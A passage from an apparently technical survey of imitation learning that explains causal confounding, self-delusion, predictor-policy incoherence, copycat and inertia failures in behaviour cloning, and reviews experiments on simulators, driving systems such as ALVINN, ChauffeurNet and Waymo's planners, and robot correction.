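Removing the action term keeps the model from treating its own actions as evidence, but it doesn't give the model the expert's knowledge. In the prize game, the corrected model wins half the time, while the expert always wins. *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) examines when a learner that sees less than the expert can match the expert's results.

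In one example, drones film cars on a highway from above. A driver reacts to the speed and position of the car ahead and to its tail light, which the drone cannot see. In a simplified version, the right action depends on both the traffic and the light, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic. The driver always acts correctly, but for any given traffic each action appears in half the records, so a clone that reproduces these proportions perfectly is right only half the time. This problem is present at the clone's first decision, before it has taken any action that it could mistake for evidence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a similar case in which human drivers hear car horns and screeching tires, but a car with only cameras and lidar cannot.

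The conditions for success use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under the simplest condition, the learner must see everything that directly influenced the expert's choice, and no unrecorded factor may influence both that choice and another variable in the diagram. Copying the expert's probabilities then reproduces the expert's results, which justifies ordinary behavior cloning in this case.

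The general condition is weaker, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim call it the *π-backdoor* criterion. It uses the causal diagram with the arrows leaving the action removed, so that only the paths through the action's causes remain. The criterion holds if some set of inputs available to the learner blocks all of those paths between the action and the result. Given those inputs, the expert's choice is related to the result only through the action's effects, and cloning the expert from them achieves the expert's results. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee those results in every world that fits the diagram.

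In the highway example, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the result, so it links the two even after accounting for the traffic. If the driver reacted to the light but the light didn't affect the result, the traffic data would suffice. Missing information is harmful only if it affects both the expert's choice and the result.

An extra input can also break a policy that worked. In one simulated version of the highway, the learner could see whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car's braking depended on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the result. A learner that used only the speed of the car ahead matched the expert's distribution of results almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the learner also used the left-hand car, the distance rose to 0.2937. Two independent causes become correlated once their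 common effect is known. If the left-hand car brakes in fine weather, for example, the tail light was probably the cause. The extra input therefore created a correlation between the expert's action and the weather that the learner could not reproduce. An extra input can also do harm through causal confusion, but in that case the model relies on the wrong cue, whereas here the policy can fail even if the model predicts the expert exactly.

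The actual probabilities sometimes allow a learner to match the expert even when the diagram can't guarantee it. In one constructed case, an expert whose choices depend on a hidden fact succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a learner that always takes the same action. The records in that case include an intermediate step between action and result, which makes it possible to calculate in advance that the learner will match the expert. These results concern a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions.

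### When a longer history helps and when it hurts

Robots often do well after learning from teachers that had more information, which seems to conflict with these negative results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Many hidden facts stay the same throughout a run and keep affecting what the learner observes. A slippery road, for example, affects the car every time it brakes, so a learner with a memory can infer that the road is slippery and then drive as the expert would. Memory doesn't help with a fact that changes from moment to moment and shows up only once, such as a horn.

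The history that a learner needs to infer the hidden fact also contains its own past actions. Swamy and colleagues show that a cloned policy's update includes a term for the expert's probability of choosing each past action, which the correct update leaves out. A learner that keeps this term tends to repeat whatever it did first. They call this *latching*. They prove that learners trained on their own rollouts can match the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the expert could recover from early mistakes. Cloning has no such guarantee, because early errors can lower a cloned policy's performance for the rest of the run.

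They tested this on the five-armed bandit, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The on-policy learner, which did not treat its own actions as evidence, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. A slight change in either error rate could make the cloned learner succeed or fail. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 steps, so its choice was right only one time in five, no better than chance.

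The calculation for arm 3 shows why the change is so abrupt. When the expert is right 60% of the time, each pull multiplies the odds of the chosen arm by 6. If feedback is right 75% of the time, a failure divides those odds by only 3, so they still double. If feedback is right 95% of the time, a failure divides them by 19, and the learner soon switches to another arm. When the expert errs more often, each pull raises the odds less, which is why cloning succeeded over a wider range of conditions when the expert was worse.

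The bandit learners applied Bayes' rule exactly, so Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks on two simulated running robots. The expert knew each run's target speed. One robot's learner could see only whether the robot was above or below that speed, and the other robot's learner found out the target after 200 steps. Cloned networks performed worse on both robots when given the last five time steps instead of only the current one. Networks trained with DAgger showed no such sharp drop, and with enough time they predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. The comparison is based on four training runs per method.

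The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't account for mistakes made while the learner is still learning. That is reasonable for a robot adjusting its speed, but a car can't safely use trial and error to learn whether a child is standing behind a parked van.

### Predictors that underrate their own future play

A predictor can also be wrong about what it will do next. Developers often steer a predictive model toward good results by conditioning it on success. For example, they train it on games labelled as won or lost, then put the label "won" at the start of a new game and let the model generate the moves. Douglas and colleagues show that this can produce needlessly cautious play even when no observation is hidden. They call the fault *predictor-policy incoherence*.

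Their example is a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2, whatever comes later. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose cards at random. After a first diamond, they win only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. After a first heart, they win half the time. Winners who began with a heart therefore outnumber those who began with a diamond by two to one, so a model conditioned on winning picks a diamond, the best first card, with probability 1/3.

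The prediction is correct for the recorded players but wrong for the model itself. Once the model has played a diamond, conditioning on a win makes it play diamonds in the remaining rounds too, so its chance of winning is 1, not 1/4. The hidden variable is now the player's own policy. In the data, an opening diamond is weak evidence of a win because most people who played one went on to play badly.

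*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes the fault as estimating the wrong chance of winning. The model's probabilities reflect how likely each action is to lead to a win if players like those in the data make the later choices, but a competent agent needs to know how likely a win is if it makes those choices itself. The two estimates differ most when a plan works only after several good moves in a row.

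The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, retrain it on those, and repeat. After the first round of conditioning, the model plays the last two cards perfectly, so a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time. Each retraining therefore doubles the odds that the model plays a diamond first.

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart on the first card | Chance of winning |
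|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1:1 | 38% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

Conditioning raises the win rate but worsens the choice of first card, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would miss the fault. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. Karwowski and Douglas prove that no round of retraining lowers the expected return. Both proofs assume that each retraining fits the new data exactly.

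Convergence can be slow. In a game with a single move, k rounds of retraining multiply the odds between two actions by the ratio of their chances of winning, raised to the power k. If one action wins 50% of the time and another 49%, a hundred rounds shift the odds by a factor of only about 7.5. Karwowski and Douglas also show that if actions have fixed consequences, retraining has the same effect as conditioning more strongly on the reward. Developers can approximate this effect without retraining by generating many attempts and keeping the best-scoring one, but this takes more computation each time the model runs.

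### Tests on a padlock and on tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both faults on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To test for self-delusion, they used a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that needed flipping. The model could learn the first ten digits from these recordings, but not the last five.

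In the records, the lock always opened once the expert had finished with the last switches, so the model predicted that it would open after its own guesses too. The researchers measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities of success match the true ones. The trained model scored 1.3863, the same as a model that is certain of an event whose true chance is one in four. The researchers then let the model play, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained it further on the results. The score fell to 0.1773.

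The model's success at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once passes through 6 of the 32 possible settings, which would open the lock 19% of the time. Neither version did better than that, so the retrained model had mostly stopped predicting success but had not learned to search for the right setting. The expert records still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

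This remedy only requires the model to act and see what really happens, in games where the hidden digits don't depend on its choices. Unlike counterfactual teaching, it doesn't require advice from someone who knows the code.

To study incoherence, the researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice on its own games and averaged the results over four repetitions. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and 0.83 after the second. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first retraining and stayed there after the second.

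Measured incoherence did not fall steadily as the scores improved. When the model moved first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. When the model moved second, incoherence fell from 6.06 to 5.20, then rose to 5.68. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees that incoherence disappears only in the limit of endless retraining. But the better scores are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the model may have benefited from practice against a random opponent, which its original training data did not represent.

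Karwowski and Douglas later redefined incoherence, partly to separate it from poor performance, since a policy can be consistent with its own future choices without being the best one. On 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, they found that the fall in incoherence under the new definition closely tracked the rise in returns over four rounds of retraining, with an average correlation of 0.98. They calculated these policies exactly and did not train a neural network.

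### What remains open for large models

The tic-tac-toe model is small, with 2.68 million parameters. In the padlock game, the researchers knew exactly what was hidden and could calculate the right answer. Nobody can do that for a language model trained on the writing of millions of people with different knowledge and aims. The toy tests show that both faults can occur in a transformer and that training a model on its own attempts can reduce false confidence. They don't measure how often either fault occurs in a large model, or how much remains after the reinforcement learning used on today's assistants. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps partly by removing these faults, and that developers might sometimes keep them on purpose to limit what a model can do.

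A language model may also be able to avoid this mistake, unlike the prize-or-frog model, because it has learned from many kinds of writers, including people who were guessing. If the context makes clear that whoever chose the earlier actions had no special knowledge, then P(a | θ) is the same for every θ, and conditioning on those actions does no harm.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report behavior that resembles latching. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text description of a ten-armed bandit and a history of earlier choices in which one action occurred up to a hundred times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if that action had earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it still explored too little because it settled early on the best of the few actions it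 had tried. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on prediction, and they found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

Self-delusion would produce such copying, but so would a tendency to continue any repeated pattern. The difference between the two models is also hard to reconcile with the claim that increasing a model's size doesn't eliminate self-delusion, unless the larger model inferred from the instructions that the earlier choices were uninformed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary whether the earlier choices appeared to come from someone who knew the best arm.

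To test for incoherence, Karwowski and Douglas propose training a sequence model on a controlled set of records from a game such as chess. Researchers could then calculate how well each move works for the recorded players and how well it works for the model, and check which of the two the model's choices follow.

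## Simulator experiments on misattributed causes

The models in the prize game and the padlock predicted the expert correctly but failed because they misread their own actions. A cloned policy can also fail because it learned the wrong cause for the expert's actions, as with the car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on. Researchers study this fault in simulators by adding a cue to the learner's input that they know the expert ignored.

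### Adding a marker of the previous action

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The expert demonstrations came from policies the researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version included the expert's previous action in the input, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small white digit in the corner of the screen. The other version replaced the extra number with random noise or, in the Atari games, left out the digit.

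Like the brake light, the marker predicts the expert's next action well, because experts often repeat an action for many steps. But a learner that relies on it tends to repeat its own actions.

Policies without the marker approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. Both versions predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error. In Pong, the network with the marker played worse even though it had the lower prediction loss.

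Analyzing the recordings did not show that the expert ignored the marker. In MountainCar, the two inputs that the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action, and the marker shared 0.65. A common statistical test for causes is whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous step is known. In this test, all three inputs carried less than 0.03 bits, and the marker carried the most. The test fails because the car's present position and speed follow almost entirely from the previous step, so even the true causes add little information. De Haan and colleagues concluded that identifying the true causes requires intervention.

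### Finding the false cue

Their remedy starts with one network that can work from any subset of its inputs. During training, the software hides a random selection of inputs from each example and tells the network which ones it hid. Each subset is a guess about what the expert was looking at, and the network contains a candidate policy for each guess. There are two ways to choose among them:

- **Asking the expert.** The software runs a mixture of the candidates, finds the situations where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It keeps the subset that best matches the answers.
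- **Trying the candidates.** The software lets different candidates act and records the total reward of each run. A regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts. This avoids testing every subset, which would mean over a billion candidates for 30 inputs.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the correct inputs. Trying candidate policies recovered most of the lost performance in tens of runs. Asking the expert also improved performance within a small number of queries, while DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. DAgger needs more queries because it uses them to train the whole policy, rather than only to choose between existing policies.

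Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. Trying candidate policies in the game restored performance on Pong and UpNDown to the level of networks trained without the marker. Both sets of networks used a compressed version of the screen, which had already lowered performance somewhat.

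The more successful method therefore needs a score for every run and has to let bad candidates act, which is harmless in Pong but not on a road. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both expert queries and rewards by choosing the situations in which the expert's demonstrations start. Randomizing these starting points breaks some accidental correlations, and their algorithm then masks any observation that shows no sign of linking the starting state to the expert's later actions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never masks a real cause. They demonstrate it on two simple control tasks, where resetting the starting state is easy.

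### When a driving model gets more history

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment with no planted cue as evidence that the problem occurs in realistic settings. The results come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving by the navigation system in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They tested each policy in eight unfamiliar places, with ten runs of about ten minutes in each. If the car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over briefly, which counted as an intervention.

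| Policy | Perplexity on expert data | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. If it is an average per action, the policy with history assigned the expert's choice a typical probability of about 43%, against 37% without history. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The training data already included recoveries from random steering errors, so a lack of recovery examples probably doesn't fully explain the worse driving.

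The comparison is harder to interpret than the Pong experiment. Collision rates varied widely, averaging 6.49 ± 5.72. A car's past positions also contain both useful information, such as its speed, and clues to its last action. The result fits causal confusion, but the experiment did not show which part of the history worsened performance.

### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar fault in a model that received no history. Its inputs were one camera image, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". In the recordings, a car with a speed of zero is usually waiting at a light or behind another car, and it stays still in nearly every such frame. A model can learn from this that a stopped car should remain stopped, which Codevilla and colleagues call the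 *inertia problem*. Removing the speed input is a poor solution because the model needs it to decide when to accelerate or brake.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" (2019) describes models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the paper's test, called NoCrash, the car has to reach 25 destinations within a time limit and without a collision. The paper counts a failure as inertia if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data.

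In an empty town and weather that were both new to the models, the model trained on 10 hours of recordings completed 91% of its trips and timed out on 4%, while the one trained on 100 hours completed 55% and timed out on 42%. Both completed more than 96% in the town where all the recordings were made. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the extra hours, which mostly repeated common behavior.

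In the new town with familiar weather, however, time-outs fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. Chance also played a large part in training. Two models that differed only in their random seed had different faults, with one more prone to hitting other vehicles and the other to stopping for no reason.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free space ahead or a green light. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

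### The copycat problem

Both the marker and the speed input let a model guess the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the resulting fault the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous action.

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 300 frames and then drives for 300. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it predicts 99.8% of the actions correctly. If it controls the car, it never leaves the light, because it keeps repeating its own previous action, which was to wait. A policy that responds to the light but gets 1% of the frames wrong drives far better, despite its lower prediction accuracy.

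Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots after hiding their speeds, so that a policy had to compare two frames to tell how the robot was moving. To measure copying, they trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In the Hopper task, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. One cloned walking robot fell because it never bent its right knee, and some cloned running robots never started to move.

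One remedy trains a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the policy to make this difficult. Removing every trace of the previous action would also remove useful information, because the next action is usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action as input, so the policy has to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. The method also adds noise to the representation to limit how much information it can carry.

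| Average reward | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Adding a second frame improved results in five of the six tasks. The extra frame provided information about speed but also made it possible to copy earlier actions, and the remedy kept more of the benefit. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the added noise had more than ten times plain cloning's error in predicting the expert, yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

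### Confounding or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but dispute that causal confounding explains them. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous situation and action as a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing is confounded in those experiments, because all the variables are observed. They write this as P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), meaning that the expert would respond to a situation in the same way whether it arose naturally or someone arranged it. A policy that predicted the expert correctly in every situation would therefore also act correctly.

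On this view, a model that relies on the light fails because its errors during braking all fall at the moment when braking has to begin. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 frames at a time. The light is off only in the first frame, so the model is correct in 98% of the braking frames. Training may produce such a model when data is limited or the network cannot represent the expert.

Spencer and colleagues also ran plain cloning on standard benchmarks with 25 demonstrations and long training. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d, against 5,496. Adding the previous action did no harm on MountainCar, where the score was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it. On Walker2d, adding it lowered the average to 4,451, but results varied too much to tell whether it did harm. They did not report results for Hopper with the previous action, or for the Atari games. Their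 results show that better training can remove the problem on an easy task, but they do not account for all the failures that de Haan and colleagues found.

They divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy.** The model can represent the expert's policy. Enough data then drives the error to zero, and plain cloning works. They place the standard benchmarks here.
- **Goldilocks.** The model cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the learner will reach. Some recordings of how to recover therefore exist, although they are rare.
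- **Hard.** The model cannot represent the expert, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited. Only further access to the expert can then help.

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits any situation at most C times as often as the expert does. With u again measuring recoverability, cloning does worse than the expert by at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. For T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 20, these limits are 2 and 10. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings of those situations. This method needs no new answers from the expert. If the weights are exact, the bound falls to Tuε, where ε is now the error on the reweighted recordings. Spencer and colleagues proved this bound but did not demonstrate an improvement, because cloning already did well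 on their benchmarks.

### What unlimited data would change

Spencer and colleagues predict that causal confusion disappears if the learner sees everything relevant, the recordings cover every combination of cue and cause, and the network is flexible enough. The rare frames in which a pedestrian is visible and the light is off would then eventually force the model to rely on the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues argue that passive recordings often cannot reveal the true causes, so more recordings of the same kind may not help. In their experiments, some policies with the marker caught up when given more demonstrations, and others did not.

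In the inertia results, more data made the cars worse, which seems to support de Haan and colleagues' explanation. But the additional hours came from the same town, so they did not provide the coverage that Spencer and colleagues say is needed. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding the same number of frames of either ordinary driving or stopped cars setting off, and comparing the results.

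Both sides agree that hidden causes can make cloning fail. Spencer and colleagues concede that this can happen even with infinite data if the recordings omit something the expert knew. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) simulates such a case with a four-legged robot that has to cross a windy maze without seeing which way its body is facing. The robot has a compass, but the wind disturbs the reading. Policies that rely on the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes, while policies that exclude it learn to navigate from position, joint angles and velocities.

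Recent papers still classify the brake-light example differently. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) treats causal confusion as one of the misleading correlations that can arise without a hidden variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the road hazard as a hidden confounder that causes both the driver to brake and the light to come on. In the original example, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, so the hazard is not hidden from the learner.

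### Recording where the expert looks

A person's eye movements can give some of the information that de Haan and colleagues obtained by asking the expert. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games and driving in CARLA. During training, an extra penalty encouraged the network to concentrate its activity on the parts of the image the person was looking at. The finished policy does not need gaze data.

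The researchers ran each game with and without a marker of the previous action. They trained eight copies of each policy and tested each copy 100 times. Plain cloning scored lower with the marker in all 15 games, with drops ranging from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack. The experiment reproduced the earlier finding with human experts and many more games.

Gaze training improved on plain cloning by an average of 27.1% with the marker present and 13.0% without it, so part of the benefit was unrelated to the marker. The repair was incomplete in 11 of the 15 games, where the gaze-trained policy with the marker still scored below plain cloning without it. In CARLA, gaze training improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, though each method had only one trained model.

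Gaze data helps when the expert doesn't look at the false cue. It can't show whether the expert relied on an object's current position or its position a moment earlier, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for the copycat problem.

### Correcting a robot without copying it

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a form of causal confusion that they say no amount of data removes. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small additional network, the *residual head*, to correct its actions. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the residual head learns to predict the difference between the operator's action and the large model's action.

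It seems natural to show the residual head the action it has to correct. Write b for the large model's action, h for the operator's action and Δ for the head's correction. The training error is then

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs b + Δ and tries to match the operator directly. If b is among the head's inputs, the head can cancel it exactly, so learning a correction is mathematically the same problem as learning the operator's whole action. For example, if the large model moves the gripper 10 mm and the operator moves it 7 mm, the target is −3. The head can produce this by negating the 10 in its input and learning the 7 from the camera images. A small network then has to learn a task from a few takeovers when the large model has just failed at it.

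Guo and colleagues present this as an answer to Spencer and colleagues, since the shortcut solves the training problem exactly and is not a side effect of scarce data. The proof holds for any amount of data, but it shows only that the two training problems are equivalent, not that the resulting policy must act badly. With unlimited takeovers and a sufficiently flexible head, cloning the operator could work well. A small head trained on a few hours of corrections performed poorly, which is what Spencer and colleagues would expect from limited data and a limited model.

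The practical remedy is to hide the large model's action from the head and show it only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a head that saw the large model's action lowered the success rate to 40.0%, while adding one that did not see the action raised it to 95.0%. In many of the failures with the head that saw the action, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. Even so, that head raised the pad's average coverage of the target from 39.3% to 50.9%.

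Two hours of human takeovers raised a real robot arm's success rate at inserting plugs into sockets from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the large model with the same two hours added to its training data gave 20.0%. These averages come from ten attempts with each of three kinds of plug. The real-robot comparison supports the method as a whole, but only the simulated test isolates the effect of giving the head the large model's action as input.

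### What planted cues can establish

When researchers plant a marker, they know that the expert never used it and that nothing else changed, so they can attribute the drop in performance to the marker. The experiments therefore show that a single irrelevant input can make a cloned policy predict better and act worse. Because the researchers chose a cue that reveals the previous action perfectly, the results don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. The damage also varies widely by task, as the range from 1% to 64% in the Atari games shows.

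Misleading cues may be harder to correct for when experimenters haven't planted them. A developer can mask a planted digit in the corner of a screen without losing useful information, but a car's speed is both a misleading cue and a necessary input. When Wen and colleagues tried de Haan and colleagues' remedy on robots with hidden speeds, it scored below two-frame cloning without a remedy in all four tasks where they could run it. They attribute this to the remedy's difficulty in separating the inputs into meaningful parts. Their own remedy worked on lists of joint positions but did not significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

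## Records from cars and robots trained on demonstrations

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN, the early steering network, drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a human driver, and it steered the van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that a network trained on a real driver would also need examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

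The next version learned from a person. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a good driver provides no off-center views from which the network could learn to recover. A worse driver would have provided those views, but the network would also have learned the steering that led to them.

Pomerleau made the missing views from the real ones. Software shifted and rotated each camera image 14 times, by up to 1.25 meters and 6 degrees, to show the road as it would look from a misplaced van. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The software also kept a varied set of 200 images, because training on a long straight stretch could make the network lose its ability to take curves. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour,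 the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

Shifted images supply recovery examples, but they don't prevent causal confusion. On a poorly defined dirt road, ALVINN drove well with a ditch on its right but swerved from side to side in the other direction, with the ditch on its left. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied heavily on the ditch, an ordinary feature of the road rather than a planted cue, and had only weak detectors for the road itself. He reports no run without the shifted images, so his results show that a network trained with them could drive, but not how badly it would have drifted without them.

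### ChauffeurNet: sixty days of driving

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that Waymo, a self-driving car company, trained on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. Other software turned the sensor data into an overhead map and converted the network's planned path into steering and acceleration, so the network only had to learn where to drive. Even with this much data, cloning wasn't enough. The simulated car got stuck behind parked vehicles that it could have passed, or hit them, and it couldn't recover when it started out of position.

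The network received the car's recent path as input, so it could predict a stop from the driver's slowing down rather than from the stop sign. To prevent this copycat problem, the researchers hid the recent path in half of the training examples. They did this for every version they compared, so the remaining failures probably had other causes.

Their remedy for drift resembles Pomerleau's. Software took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. The researchers deliberately allowed some of the altered paths to hit other cars or leave the road, and they added penalties for overlapping with other objects or leaving the road. The human drivers never crashed, so a network that closely followed the original recordings would rarely have triggered these penalties. In the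 final version, the software also switched off the imitation penalty for a random half of the examples, so that the network would not just copy the bad paths.

The researchers tested each version in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind. When the car approached a curve from the wrong position, plain cloning never recovered. Adding altered paths let the car recover in about half the scenarios, and giving imitation less weight relative to the new penalties let it recover in all 20, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% with so few scenarios. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the final version hit it 10% of the time and every other version about half the time. The final version did worse behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

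These versions used the same data and network design and mostly differed by one ingredient at a time, so the comparison is better evidence about causes than most work on real vehicles, although it was done in simulation. The researchers then put the final version in a real car and saw the same behaviors, but they published videos and not failure rates. They acknowledged that this version was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

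### Combining imitation with a safety reward

Waymo later had enough data to sort its results by difficulty. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. A separate model rated each segment by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in it.

The researchers compared cloning with three methods that let the policy act in simulation during training. Closed-loop imitation rewards the policy for producing runs that resemble the expert's. Reinforcement learning alone uses a reward based only on the distance to other objects and to the edge of the road. The combined method maximizes

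expected total reward + λ · average of ln π(a | s) over the human data

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The human data guide the policy in familiar situations, and the reward takes over where there are few or no examples. The table shows results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road within ten seconds.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
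|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues report that failures on the hardest scenarios fell from 4.21% to 2.59%, a 38% reduction. Compared with cloning, the reduction was 55%. Across all scenarios, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy covered less distance than the cloned one, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. A small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

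The choice of training data mattered about as much as the method. Cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenarios when trained on all the segments. Training it on only the most difficult tenth cut that rate by 41%, to 5.79%, without any reward or practice.

The other vehicles in the simulation repeated their recorded movements and could not react. The researchers examined 40 failures by the combined policy. In 15 of them, another vehicle ran into the policy's car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers might have braked, so this policy's failure rate in the simulation is probably too high.

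### Good scores on recordings and bad driving

ChauffeurNet's plain cloning version predicted 10,000 recorded examples more accurately than the final version, although it drove far worse. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found the same mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance across many planners. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores open-loop and closed-loop tests from 0 to 100.

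| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
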